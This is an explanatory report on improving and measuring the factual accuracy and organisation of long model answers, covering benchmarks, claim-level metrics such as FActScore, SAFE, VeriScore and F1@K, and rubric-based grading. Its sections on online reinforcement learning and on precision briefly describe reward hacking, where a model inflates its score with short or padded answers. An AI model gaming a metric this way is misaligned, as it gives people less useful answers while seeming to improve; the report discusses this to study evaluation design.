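# Training Language Models to Write Accurate and Well-Organised Long Answers

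## What makes a long answer good, and what are the ways to improve it?

Long-form question answering is the task of answering a question in one or more paragraphs rather than with a single name, number or date. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a great deal of it. They write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and adding it to the text. When asked about the causes of a war or the treatment options for a disease, they usually give a long-form answer that makes many separate factual statements.

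A long answer can be fluent but wrong, or accurate but so badly organised that few readers will follow it. To improve long answers, developers can either train the model further so that it writes better ones unaided, or leave the model unchanged and add a procedure that checks and revises each draft.

### Fluency, accuracy and organisation

Fluency is how grammatical and readable the sentences are, whether or not they are true. Factual accuracy is whether the statements are true. Researchers usually measure it by splitting the answer into atomic claims (statements that each contain one piece of information) and calculating the share that the evidence supports. Organisation, or structure, is how the points are ordered, grouped and connected.

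These qualities are independent, in the sense that an answer can fail on any one of them and do well on the other two. Consider the question of how yeast makes bread dough rise. Here is an answer that reads well, follows a sensible order and contains a false claim:

> Yeast is a single-celled fungus. Once a baker has mixed it into the dough, it feeds on sugars from the flour and gives off oxygen. Gluten, a stretchy protein in the dough, traps this gas in bubbles, and the bubbles make the dough swell. In the oven the heat kills the yeast and sets the loaf.

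The gas is in fact carbon dioxide. Nothing in the prose gives the mistake away, and a reader who does not already know the chemistry has no reason to stop at the word "oxygen". The same answer with the right gas and bad sentences might look like this:

> Yeast it is fungus of single cell. After baker is mix it in dough, it feed on sugars from flour and carbon dioxide give off. Gluten, protein what stretches in the dough, this gas in bubbles is trap, and bubbles makes dough to swell. In oven heat the yeast kill and loaf set.

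And here every sentence is both true and grammatical, but the order is a jumble:

> In the oven the heat kills the yeast and sets the loaf. Gluten is a stretchy protein in the dough. Bubbles make the dough swell. Yeast feeds on sugars from the flour. The bubbles contain carbon dioxide, which gluten traps. Yeast is a single-celled fungus. It gives off the carbon dioxide after a baker has mixed it into the dough.

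A patient reader can work out the process from the jumbled version, but has to put the steps in order. This disorder is visible only in the text as a whole, whereas a single wrong word made the oxygen answer inaccurate. A checker that assesses claims one at a time will therefore miss the disorder and give the jumbled answer the same mark as an orderly one with the same claims.

Accuracy also depends on scope and date. Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Their report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes many reliable answers, but also some that presented outdated figures as current or rules from one part of the United Kingdom as applying everywhere. A rule that holds only in Scotland is false when stated for the whole country, so leaving out a caveat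 can be a factual error.

### Why length makes accuracy harder

If each claim in an answer is true with probability *p*, and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims has no errors with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that gets 98% of its claims right would then make no errors in about 60% of its 25-claim answers, and in only 13% of its 100-claim answers. For 95% of its 25-claim answers to be free of errors, it would have to get about 99.8% of its claims right, which means cutting its errors from one claim in 50 to roughly one in 500.

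Real errors are not independent. If a model confuses two people who share a name, most of the claims in its answer will be wrong. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors falls in fewer answers, so more answers are error-free. With 25 claims that are each 98% likely to be correct, the share of error-free answers could be anywhere between 50% (if no answer ever contains two errors) and 98% (if errors only ever come 25 at a time). The 60% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore a rough guide. But longer answers are still less likely to be error-free, except in the extreme case where the claims in an answer are either all right or all wrong.

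The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same as answers get longer. This is probably optimistic, because longer answers tend to go into finer detail, where models are weakest.

### How often leading models get facts wrong

Two benchmarks give a fair idea of current error rates, though they measure different things. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) starts from 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model playing the user then added two follow-up questions to each conversation. The models under test were told to cite sources for their factual claims. A model grader (a language model that scores answers) extracted atomic claims, looked up the cited sources, in full text where it could, and failed any claim whose source did not exist or did not support it. For coding, the grader judged each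 response as a whole and failed it for a single invented package or function. The table shows the failure rates, in per cent, for the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
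| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search helped a great deal on research and medical questions but hardly at all on some others. It also reduced invented sources more than invented details. On the research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still did not match the cited source. GPT-5.2-thinking with search had rates of 6.4% for bad references and 51.6% for mismatched claims. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while the details appear only in the full text, often in PDFs that the models could not open.

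A failure rate of 30% includes true claims with the wrong citation, so the share of false statements may be lower. The questions are also hard by design. On LongFact, an older benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, even without web search. The grader also makes mistakes. In a check of some 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Both models in the table date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better, since within each family the more capable models failed less often (GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% without extended reasoning, against 71.8% for GPT-5).

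The results on the legal questions also suggest that longer answers can contain more errors, but do not always. When the researchers raised Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high, its answers became more detailed, and the number of claims in the graded sample rose from 1,184 to 1,454. Its failure rate barely changed (46.2% to 44.8%), so the number of failed claims rose from about 547 to about 651. GPT-5.2 also made more claims at high effort than with no reasoning (1,477 versus 1,267), but its failure rate fell by almost half, so its failed claims fell from about 588 to about 380.

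The other benchmark, AA-Omniscience, comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis and covers the leading models of late 2026. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. The questions call for short answers, and the models have no web search, because the aim is to measure what they can recall. The benchmark therefore doesn't test long answers, though a model that lacks a fact will lack it in a long answer too.

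In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the revised set, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It declined to answer or was only partly right on the remaining 9% or so.

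The same page gives a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did *not* get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, while the figures above imply a rate of nearly 60% for Fable 5.2. A model can do well on this measure while knowing very little, as long as it declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third. A model can also gain knowledge without getting better at declining questions it can't answer. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), and the two effects cancelled out in the net score.

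Developers' own figures tend to be lower, and they sometimes change. Early archived versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but a version from about two hours later gave 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said the changes were fixes to make the numbers reflect its best estimate of performance.

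### Four ways to improve an answer

In this report, the base model is the model a method starts from, whatever training it has already had, though the term often means a model trained only on raw text. Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning all change the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that its output depends on. A debate-and-verification pipeline changes only the procedure that produces the answer.

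In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect questions with good answers written by people or a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. At each position, the training procedure measures the probability the model assigned to the next token in the example and adjusts the weights to raise it. To correct the oxygen mistake, developers would include an answer that has "carbon dioxide" in the right place. However, the standard version of SFT treats that phrase as no more important than any other of the same length.

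Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on questions that each have two answers, one of which a person or a model grader has judged to be better. Training adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. If the two answers differed only in the name of the gas, the comparison would isolate the error, which an example alone cannot do. But most real pairs differ in many ways at once, and the preference label does not show which difference led to the preference. If the better answers also happen to be longer, the model may learn to write longer answers.

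In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, a program or a model grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The feedback therefore applies to what the model is writing now, including any new mistakes it has picked up, whereas SFT and DPO usually use a collection prepared beforehand. One drawback is that the scorer must run on every new answer. Another is reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise its score in ways that do not improve what the score was meant to measure. For example, if the score were simply the share of claims that are true, an answer consisting of one obviously true sentence would get full marks.

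A debate-and-verification pipeline uses written criticism to revise an answer. One model call drafts the answer, others argue over its claims and check them against evidence, and another revises the text. Written criticism can state exactly what is wrong (for example, that yeast gives off carbon dioxide, not oxygen), so it is far more specific than a score or a preference. But the pipeline doesn't change the model's weights, so without it the model is as likely as ever to repeat the mistake. The pipeline also adds several model calls to every answer, whereas developers pay for training mainly once.

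The methods can be combined. For example, a faulty draft and its corrected revision make a pair for DPO, and the revision can also serve as an example for SFT. But all the methods depend on a person, a program or another model that can tell true claims from false ones. If a grader accepts the false claim that yeast gives off oxygen, its comparisons, scores and criticisms will all make the answer less accurate.

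## How is the factual accuracy of a long answer measured?

Long answers are rarely all true or all false, so researchers usually give them a percentage rather than a pass or fail. Even a single sentence can be mixed. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences combined information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. They therefore checked atomic claims instead of sentences, and most later methods follow the same four steps:

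1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims. In the oxygen answer about bread, the sentence "Once a baker has mixed it into the dough, it feeds on sugars from the flour and gives off oxygen" yields claims such as "Yeast feeds on sugars from the flour" and "Yeast gives off oxygen". The model has to replace "it" with "yeast", or nobody could check the claims on their own.
2. A program retrieves evidence for each claim, either from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or through a web search.
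3. A language model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported or not supported. (In some newer systems several models debate the label, as a later section describes.)
4. A formula combines the labels into a score for the answer. The average over many answers is the model's score.

The best-known versions of this procedure are FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, which date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers still use all three. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies them side by side to summaries, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

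### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues developed FActScore on biographies. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based system Perplexity AI about 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, using the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name. Freelance annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims for each answer. Others then marked each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. Where two annotators labelled the same answers, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%.

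The method assumes that the evidence settles each claim beyond debate, that all claims matter equally, and that the source is consistent. Biographies suit these assumptions, though the second is a large simplification even for them, since a wrong cause of death counts the same as a wrong middle name.

Human labelling cost $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true. With the best variant for each system being evaluated, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one. These are average scores, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out, so close agreement can hide errors on individual claims. The best variant also differed between systems, and one that was almost exactly right about Perplexity overrated ChatGPT by 17 points.

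SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the approach beyond biographies. FActScore leaves pronouns in its claims ("His notable film credits include The Game"), which is fine when the checker already has the right person's Wikipedia page but makes a web search useless. SAFE therefore rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, uses a model to filter out claims that are irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with Google Search.

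An independent test suggests that the change of evidence helped. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority verdict on 84.5% of them and FActScore on 70.0%. Some of this gap is probably because the annotators could look beyond Wikipedia. Rejecting a true claim because it is missing from Wikipedia counts as an error in this test, but did not in FActScore's original one. SAFE also cost far more, at about 49 cents per answer against 2 cents for FActScore, and took about 28 minutes against 40 seconds.

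A few months after SAFE, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both earlier methods try to turn everything in an answer into a claim, including opinions, examples and advice. When they ran SAFE's extraction steps on a range of texts, the output included "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split a single remark, that Longwood House is among the world's best Napoleonic museums, into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is among the best of them, and that it is among the best of them worldwide.

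If a method splits a remark into four parts and the whole remark is true, the answer gets four credits. If only the last part is wrong, the answer still gets three of the four. The same text can therefore get different scores depending on how finely a method splits it.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. The extractor reads each sentence together with the question and a few neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google search query. A verifier reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results, but not the pages themselves, and accepts the claim only if the results support every part of it.

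Song and colleagues dropped SAFE's relevance check because it seemed to do more harm than good. When they applied it to five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of those were relevant. One text answered a question about beautifully decorated castles, and the check removed the date of a castle given as an example. The test was small, and dropping the check left VeriScore with no way to exclude claims that are true but irrelevant.

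Three human annotators each compared the lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and they preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of the 360 comparisons. The test somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the instructions asked annotators to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce. The test also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the silliest claims.

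For the labelling step, annotators read the search results for 320 claims and decided whether they supported each one. Three people labelled 50 of these claims, and all three agreed on 82% of them. An open-weight verifier trained by Song and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.84 against the human labels. (This F1 measures how well the verifier sorts claims, and is not the same as the F1@K score below.) These results show that people and models can tell whether a set of search results supports a claim, but not how often the verdict matches the truth.

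Agreement can be much lower on specialised subjects. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared VeriScore with human judgements of scientific claims. They agreed 69% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even these figures may overstate agreement, because the annotators relied mainly on VeriScore's own search snippets. The human judgements were not always a reliable standard either, since the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.06 in the arts and humanities.

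### Precision, recall and F1@K

Suppose an answer contains *T* claims, of which the evidence supports *S*. Factual precision is the share of claims with support:

*P* = *S* / *T*

FActScore is the average of this number over all the prompts the model answers. Precision does not measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England that mentions her removal from the line of succession but never explains how she became queen.

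Recall is meant to capture such gaps. Ideally it would be the share of all the relevant facts that the answer includes, but nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in, say, an account of the International Monetary Fund. SAFE and VeriScore instead pick a number *K* and treat an answer as complete once it has *K* supported claims:

*R* = min(1, *S* / *K*)

The score F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

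F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. If an answer makes 25 claims, 10 of which are supported, and *K* is 20, then precision is 10/25 = 0.40, recall is 10/20 = 0.50, and F1@20 is 0.44.

Now suppose that four of the ten supported claims are irrelevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) calls these filler claims, and VeriScore gives them full credit. A scorer can withhold that credit in two ways. One is to count the four claims as unsupported, so that *S* falls to 6 and *T* stays at 25. The other is to remove them altogether, so that *S* falls to 6 and *T* falls to 21.

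| Version of the answer | *T* | *S* | Precision | Recall (*K* = 20) | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler claims count as supported | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Filler claims stay in the total but earn no credit | 25 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Filler claims leave the total too | 21 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Answer cut to five supported claims | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

This report uses the first convention, which counts filler in the total. The published figures of Amatya and colleagues fit this convention, as do the human-labelled scores in *FActScore*. ChatGPT's 58.3%, for instance, can be reproduced only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. SAFE uses the other convention. It discards claims that fail its relevance check and verifies only the rest.

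### Why precision alone favours short answers

The last row of the table shows the problem with precision. Cutting the answer to five supported claims raises its precision from 0.40 to 1.00, although the reader learns half as much. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that a model can produce one correct fact far more easily than 50 without a mistake, so training on precision alone encourages the reward hacking described earlier.

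Stopping early also helps because claims near the end of an answer can be less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues found a marked drop in the biographies they studied, for all three systems. They suggest that the opening facts, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in the training data, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. Accuracy was also lower for rarer subjects, with ChatGPT's score falling from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

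F1@K, by contrast, can reward adding claims that are probably unsupported. As long as an answer has no more than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*), so an extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current F1@K. For the example answer, that threshold is 22%. Adding eight claims, six of them unsupported, would lower its precision from 0.40 to 0.36 but raise its F1@20 from 0.444 to 0.453. Once an answer has *K* supported claims, recall is at its maximum, and further claims raise the score only if they raise precision.

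The effect of length appears in Song and colleagues' tests of two versions of GPT-3.5. The version that wrote about 16 sentences per answer had an average VeriScore of 56.0, while the version that wrote about nine averaged 43.5. The researchers attribute the difference to recall.

### Why *K* is arbitrary

Song and colleagues set *K* separately for each kind of question, at the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they were testing. *K* was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot prompts. This makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the test. If a researcher adds several wordy models, the median rises and every existing answer with fewer claims than the new *K* loses recall.

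Other papers choose *K* differently. *Only Say What You Know* sets it to the median number of supported claims instead of all claims, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 64 for LongFact. The example answer above would score 0.56 with *K* at 11 and 0.22 with *K* at 64. Amatya and colleagues found that such changes can shift scores by more than the training methods being compared do, as a later section explains.

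There is also no reason why every question in a set should need the same number of facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call *K* "semi-arbitrary" for this reason and leave it out. They report precision and *S*, which they call "detail level". This avoids the arbitrary constant but leaves the reader with two numbers and no rule for trading one off against the other. It doesn't measure relevance either. A model that recited the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question would do very well on both numbers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore add a third measure, in which a model grader compares the whole answer with the base model's.

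### True claims without evidence

A claim can fail verification because the evidence contradicts it or because the search found nothing useful. VeriScore originally had separate labels for the two cases, but Song and colleagues merged them into "unsupported" after finding hardly any contradictions. Of the 320 claims their annotators checked, the search results supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. So the search found evidence against only about 6% of the claims that the merged label would cover. Many more of them could be false, but the number can't be determined from the label alone.

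Further reading rarely showed whether an undecided claim was true. Song and colleagues checked 15 of these claims against the full web pages behind the snippets. One claim was true, and two were too vague to check. They ran more searches on the remaining 12 and found weak evidence against one and nothing decisive on the others.

Claims that connect facts are most at risk of being wrongly rejected. One model wrote that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A search can confirm the championship and the reputation separately, but few web pages will state outright that the victory solidified the reputation. An answer that explains causes may therefore score worse than a list of names and dates, even if both are entirely true. A human audit by Amatya and colleagues is consistent with this, since it found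 that VeriScore is wrong far more often when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. They also found that scores change a great deal with the choice of evidence source.

Unsupported claims include false claims, vague ones and true ones that are hard to look up. If training changes a model's style, the model could raise its score by switching to claims that are easier to find on the web. The problem is smaller when two models answer the same questions in a similar style, since scoring errors should affect both about equally.

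### The prompt sets

The choice of questions affects the score at least as much as the formula. The table describes the question sets that most experiments in this report use. The last column gives DeepSeek V3's precision, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured with VeriScore. The model is older and had no web search, so its figures are useful only for comparing the sets.

| Prompt set | Where the prompts come from | Prompts in the test | DeepSeek V3's precision (%) |
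|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-4 wrote questions about objects and concepts in 38 topics | 250 | 75.0 |
| AlpacaFact | Fact-seeking instructions from a set of 805 real user requests | 241 | 66.9 |
| FactBench (hard tier) | Real chatbot conversations, filtered automatically | 532 | 62.9 |
| Biography | "Tell me a bio of" plus a name from Wikipedia | 183 | 39.8 |
| FACTORY (hard split) | Model-written questions that people checked and edited | 421 | 22.3 |

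Biography is the simplest and narrowest set, and it is hard mainly because it includes many little-known people. LongFact covers more topics but asks mostly about well-documented subjects, and AlpacaFact is closer to what people ask chatbots. *FactBench* (2025) also draws on real requests. It selects about 1,000 that often lead models to make factual errors and sorts them into easy, moderate and hard tiers.

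Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the question set in *FACTORY* because they had found many faulty questions in LongFact and FactBench. LongFact includes "Who is Emilia Chico?", about a person with no public profile, and a question about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed. FactBench's hard tier includes a request for the strongest countries in a video game. About 16% of the prompts in that tier contain words such as "best" or "top", which usually call for an opinion. A checker will find little evidence for an opinion, so these prompts lower a model's precision without testing its knowledge.

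To build FACTORY, the researchers had language models write questions on subjects taken from Wikipedia titles. They discarded questions that models could not answer from retrieved documents and those on which Meta's Llama models reached 60% precision or more. Then 39 annotators edited or rejected the rest so that each question was clear, answerable and unlikely to go out of date, which left 10,156 prompts. A typical prompt is about the challenges the football coach Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons at Cape Town City FC, and how the team did in league and cup.

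Six leading models of early 2025, all with access to retrieved documents, answered questions from each set, and people checked 100 sentences per model. Precision was about 90% on LongFact, 85% on FactBench's hard tier, 75% on FACTORY and 60% on its hard split. Strong models therefore have little room to improve on LongFact, though it can still distinguish between small ones.

Low scores on the hard split, including the 60% figure, are partly a result of selection, because the split consists of prompts on which some of the tested models had already scored around 50%. The earlier filter also used VeriScore, so it may have favoured questions whose answers are hard to verify as well as questions that are hard to answer. But the annotators, who could search the web freely, also found no support for about 40% of the claims.

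The 60% on the hard split is also far above the 22.3% in the table, although DeepSeek V3 was one of the six models. One test gave it retrieved documents and used human checkers, and the other did neither. Precision figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the prompts, the evidence and the checker all match.

### Conversations of several turns

All these sets ask a single question and score a single answer. In practice, people often ask a few other questions before their main one, and by then the model's earlier answers, including any mistakes, are part of its input. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with 801 questions, of which 300 are on finance, 300 on law and 201 on medicine. Each follows one to four earlier questions. The model answers every question in turn, so the conversation history contains its own answers, and only the last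 answer is scored.

KnowMT-Bench also does not need *K*. The researchers split each question's reference answer into facts that a good answer must contain, then checked the results by hand. The benchmark has 4,467 of these facts, between five and six per question. Recall is the share of them that the model's answer contains. For single questions, *VeriFact* (2025) uses a similar method, with reference facts taken partly from highly rated Reddit answers.

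A model grader decides whether the reference answer supports each of the model's statements, contradicts it or does neither. Only contradictions count as hallucinations, so a true statement is not marked false just because the reference answer lacks evidence for it. On 1,687 judgements, the grader reached an F1 score of 83.6% against the majority view of human annotators. The researchers also report how many tokens an answer uses per correct fact, which gives some idea of padding.

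Most models did worse when they were asked a question at the end of a conversation than when they were asked it on its own. They covered the facts less well, contradicted the reference more often and used more words for each correct fact. The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to misinformation in the models' own earlier answers. Retrieving documents for the model to read could reverse the decline.

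Fixed reference answers average only 95 tokens, and a correct statement that goes beyond them earns no credit for precision. Adding a useful caveat to a legal answer can therefore lower a model's precision, just as a true claim would under VeriScore if the search failed to confirm it.

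## How do rubrics score fluency and organisation?

Every claim in the jumbled bread answer is true, so a fact-checker has no reason to mark it down. To score its order, a grader must compare the whole text with either a human-written reference answer or a list of criteria. Researchers tried reference answers first, because a simple program can count the words that two texts share.

### Why word overlap fails

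The best-known overlap measure is ROUGE, which was designed for summaries. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts shared words and ignores their order. If the reference is the first bread answer with "oxygen" corrected to "carbon dioxide", the uncorrected answer scores about 97%, since only the name of the gas differs, and the jumbled answer about 87%. Another version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It penalises the jumbled answer more, but it also penalises a good answer that uses different words or puts the points in another sensible order.

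Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested ROUGE-L on questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. A response that only repeated the question five times scored 20.0, while two question-answering systems scored 16.1 and 18.5. The researchers' own system scored 24.4. The longest human answer to each question scored only 21.2 when compared with the other human answers. Yet people preferred that human answer to the researchers' system's answer in 68% of comparisons, and preferred the system's in 14%. One reason for the low human score is that Reddit users can read earlier replies and may try not to repeat them.

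*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu et al., 2023) tested how often automatic measures pick the answer that people prefer. Across five sets of comparisons, ROUGE scored the preferred answer higher 43% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing the longer answer matched people's preference 48% to 68% of the time. ROUGE was no better at predicting which answer people found more coherent (46% to 54%).

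ROUGE nevertheless remains in use. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, noted that most evaluations of long answers still relied on matching strings or short runs of words. *All for law and law for all* (2025) reports that a legal research system's ROUGE recall fell steadily across a series of settings, while its scores for relevance and for support from the retrieved documents rose or levelled off. The researchers stopped using ROUGE.

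### Kinds of rubric

A rubric replaces the reference answer with written criteria. A general rubric applies the same criteria to every question, such as "Is the answer well organised?" Other rubrics have criteria written for a single question, such as "Does the answer explain where the gas comes from before it explains how gluten traps it?" The second criterion is easier to apply, but someone has to write new criteria for each question, and an answer with a different, equally good structure may fail them.

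Rubrics also differ in whether graders use a scale or a yes-or-no checklist. A scale lets graders distinguish slightly disorganised answers from badly disorganised ones, but two graders may disagree about what a 3 means. A checklist leaves less room for disagreement, but it doesn't separate one misplaced sentence from total disorder unless it splits organisation into several items.

Fluency and organisation are among the harder qualities for raters to agree on. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two patient actors each completed the same ten medical scenarios with human doctors and two AI systems. Rankings based on total scores from a case-specific rubric agreed closely (0.915, where 1 is perfect agreement). On a universal rubric, agreement was moderate to high for several clinical skills but poor for explaining information clearly. Part of this gap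 arises simply because a total over many items is steadier than a single rating.

### Organisation in STORM and WritingBench

The STORM system researches a topic, drafts an outline and then writes a Wikipedia-like article. In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) scored the outline and the article separately.

The outline score is the share of headings in the human-written Wikipedia article that the outline covers. A program compares the meanings of headings, so the wording need not match. With GPT-4, STORM's outlines scored 92.7%, against 87.7% when the model wrote an outline directly. The formula treats the headings as a set, so shuffling them would not change the score.

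The researchers and two experienced Wikipedia editors developed a general rubric for scoring articles on four criteria, one of which is "Coherence and Organization". The rubric describes each level from 1 to 5 for every criterion. An article gets a 1 if it lacks logical structure, a 3 if it mostly follows a clear structure with some lapses, and a 5 if it has "seamless transitions and a clear argument".

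When a model grader applied this wording, its organisation scores barely differed between systems. STORM scored 4.82 and the best comparison system 4.79. A version of STORM without the outline stage scored 4.87, although the outline was supposed to improve the structure. Ten Wikipedia editors, using a similar seven-level rubric on 20 pairs of articles, gave STORM 4.00 and the comparison system 3.25, the largest gap on any of their five criteria.

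The model's scores were so close to the maximum that they left little room for differences. The researchers also cut long articles to 2,000 words before the grader read them, removing material from the shortest sections, which can damage the structure being graded. The editors' scores are not a firm standard either, because their agreement on organisation was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the lowest of the five criteria. The difference between the averages was statistically significant, but one editor's rating of one article is weak evidence.

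*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,239 writing tasks, from legal opinions to lesson plans. A language model reads each task and writes five criteria for it, each with a name, a description and an account of what earns 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 or 9–10 points. A grader scores each criterion separately and gives a reason, and the final score is the average of the five. The prompt for writing criteria mentions coherence, along with relevance, depth, specificity and adherence to the task. It does not require a separate criterion for organisation, so the weight of organisation varies from task to task.

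To test the criteria, five annotators compared pairs of responses to 300 tasks. The table shows how often the results from each kind of rubric matched their preferences.

| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o as grader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as grader |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all tasks | 69% | 65% |
| Written by experts for each domain | 40% | 59% |
| Written by a model for each task | 79% | 87% |

Task-specific criteria did best with both graders. The experts' domain criteria did poorly, which suggests that a partly tailored rubric can be worse than a general one, perhaps because tasks within a domain vary so much. Wu and colleagues also trained a small grader, which matched the annotators' judgements 83% of the time. They limited its input to 2,048 tokens, while the benchmark allows responses of up to 16,000, so it presumably could not assess the overall structure of the longest responses.

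### HealthBench's checklists

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations with checklists that physicians wrote. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. Most criteria apply to only one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews on 3,474 of the questions. The checklists for those questions had 35,028 criteria for specific conversations and 6,152 shared by several, with a median of 12 criteria per answer.

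Physicians also judged whether 29,511 model responses met criteria from a shared set of 34, so a model grader can be tested against their verdicts. On a sample of 3,000 responses, GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.71. (Macro-F1 is the average of the grader's F1 scores on "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common verdict.) The physicians' verdicts are themselves uncertain. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so when they disagreed there was usually no majority.

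HealthBench's criteria cover communication as well as factual accuracy and safety, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified the criteria and found that 76% of the weight rewards an answer for including particular content. An answer could therefore earn most of the points with its content in almost any order.

### Which criteria predict what people prefer?

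STORM's rubric reports a separate score for each criterion, WritingBench gives its five criteria equal weight, and HealthBench's physicians chose how many points each criterion is worth. Weights can also be estimated from people's choices between answers. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of long answers to about 300,000 questions. They combined three existing collections and used Llama 4 to remove prompts that did not call for a long, factual answer.

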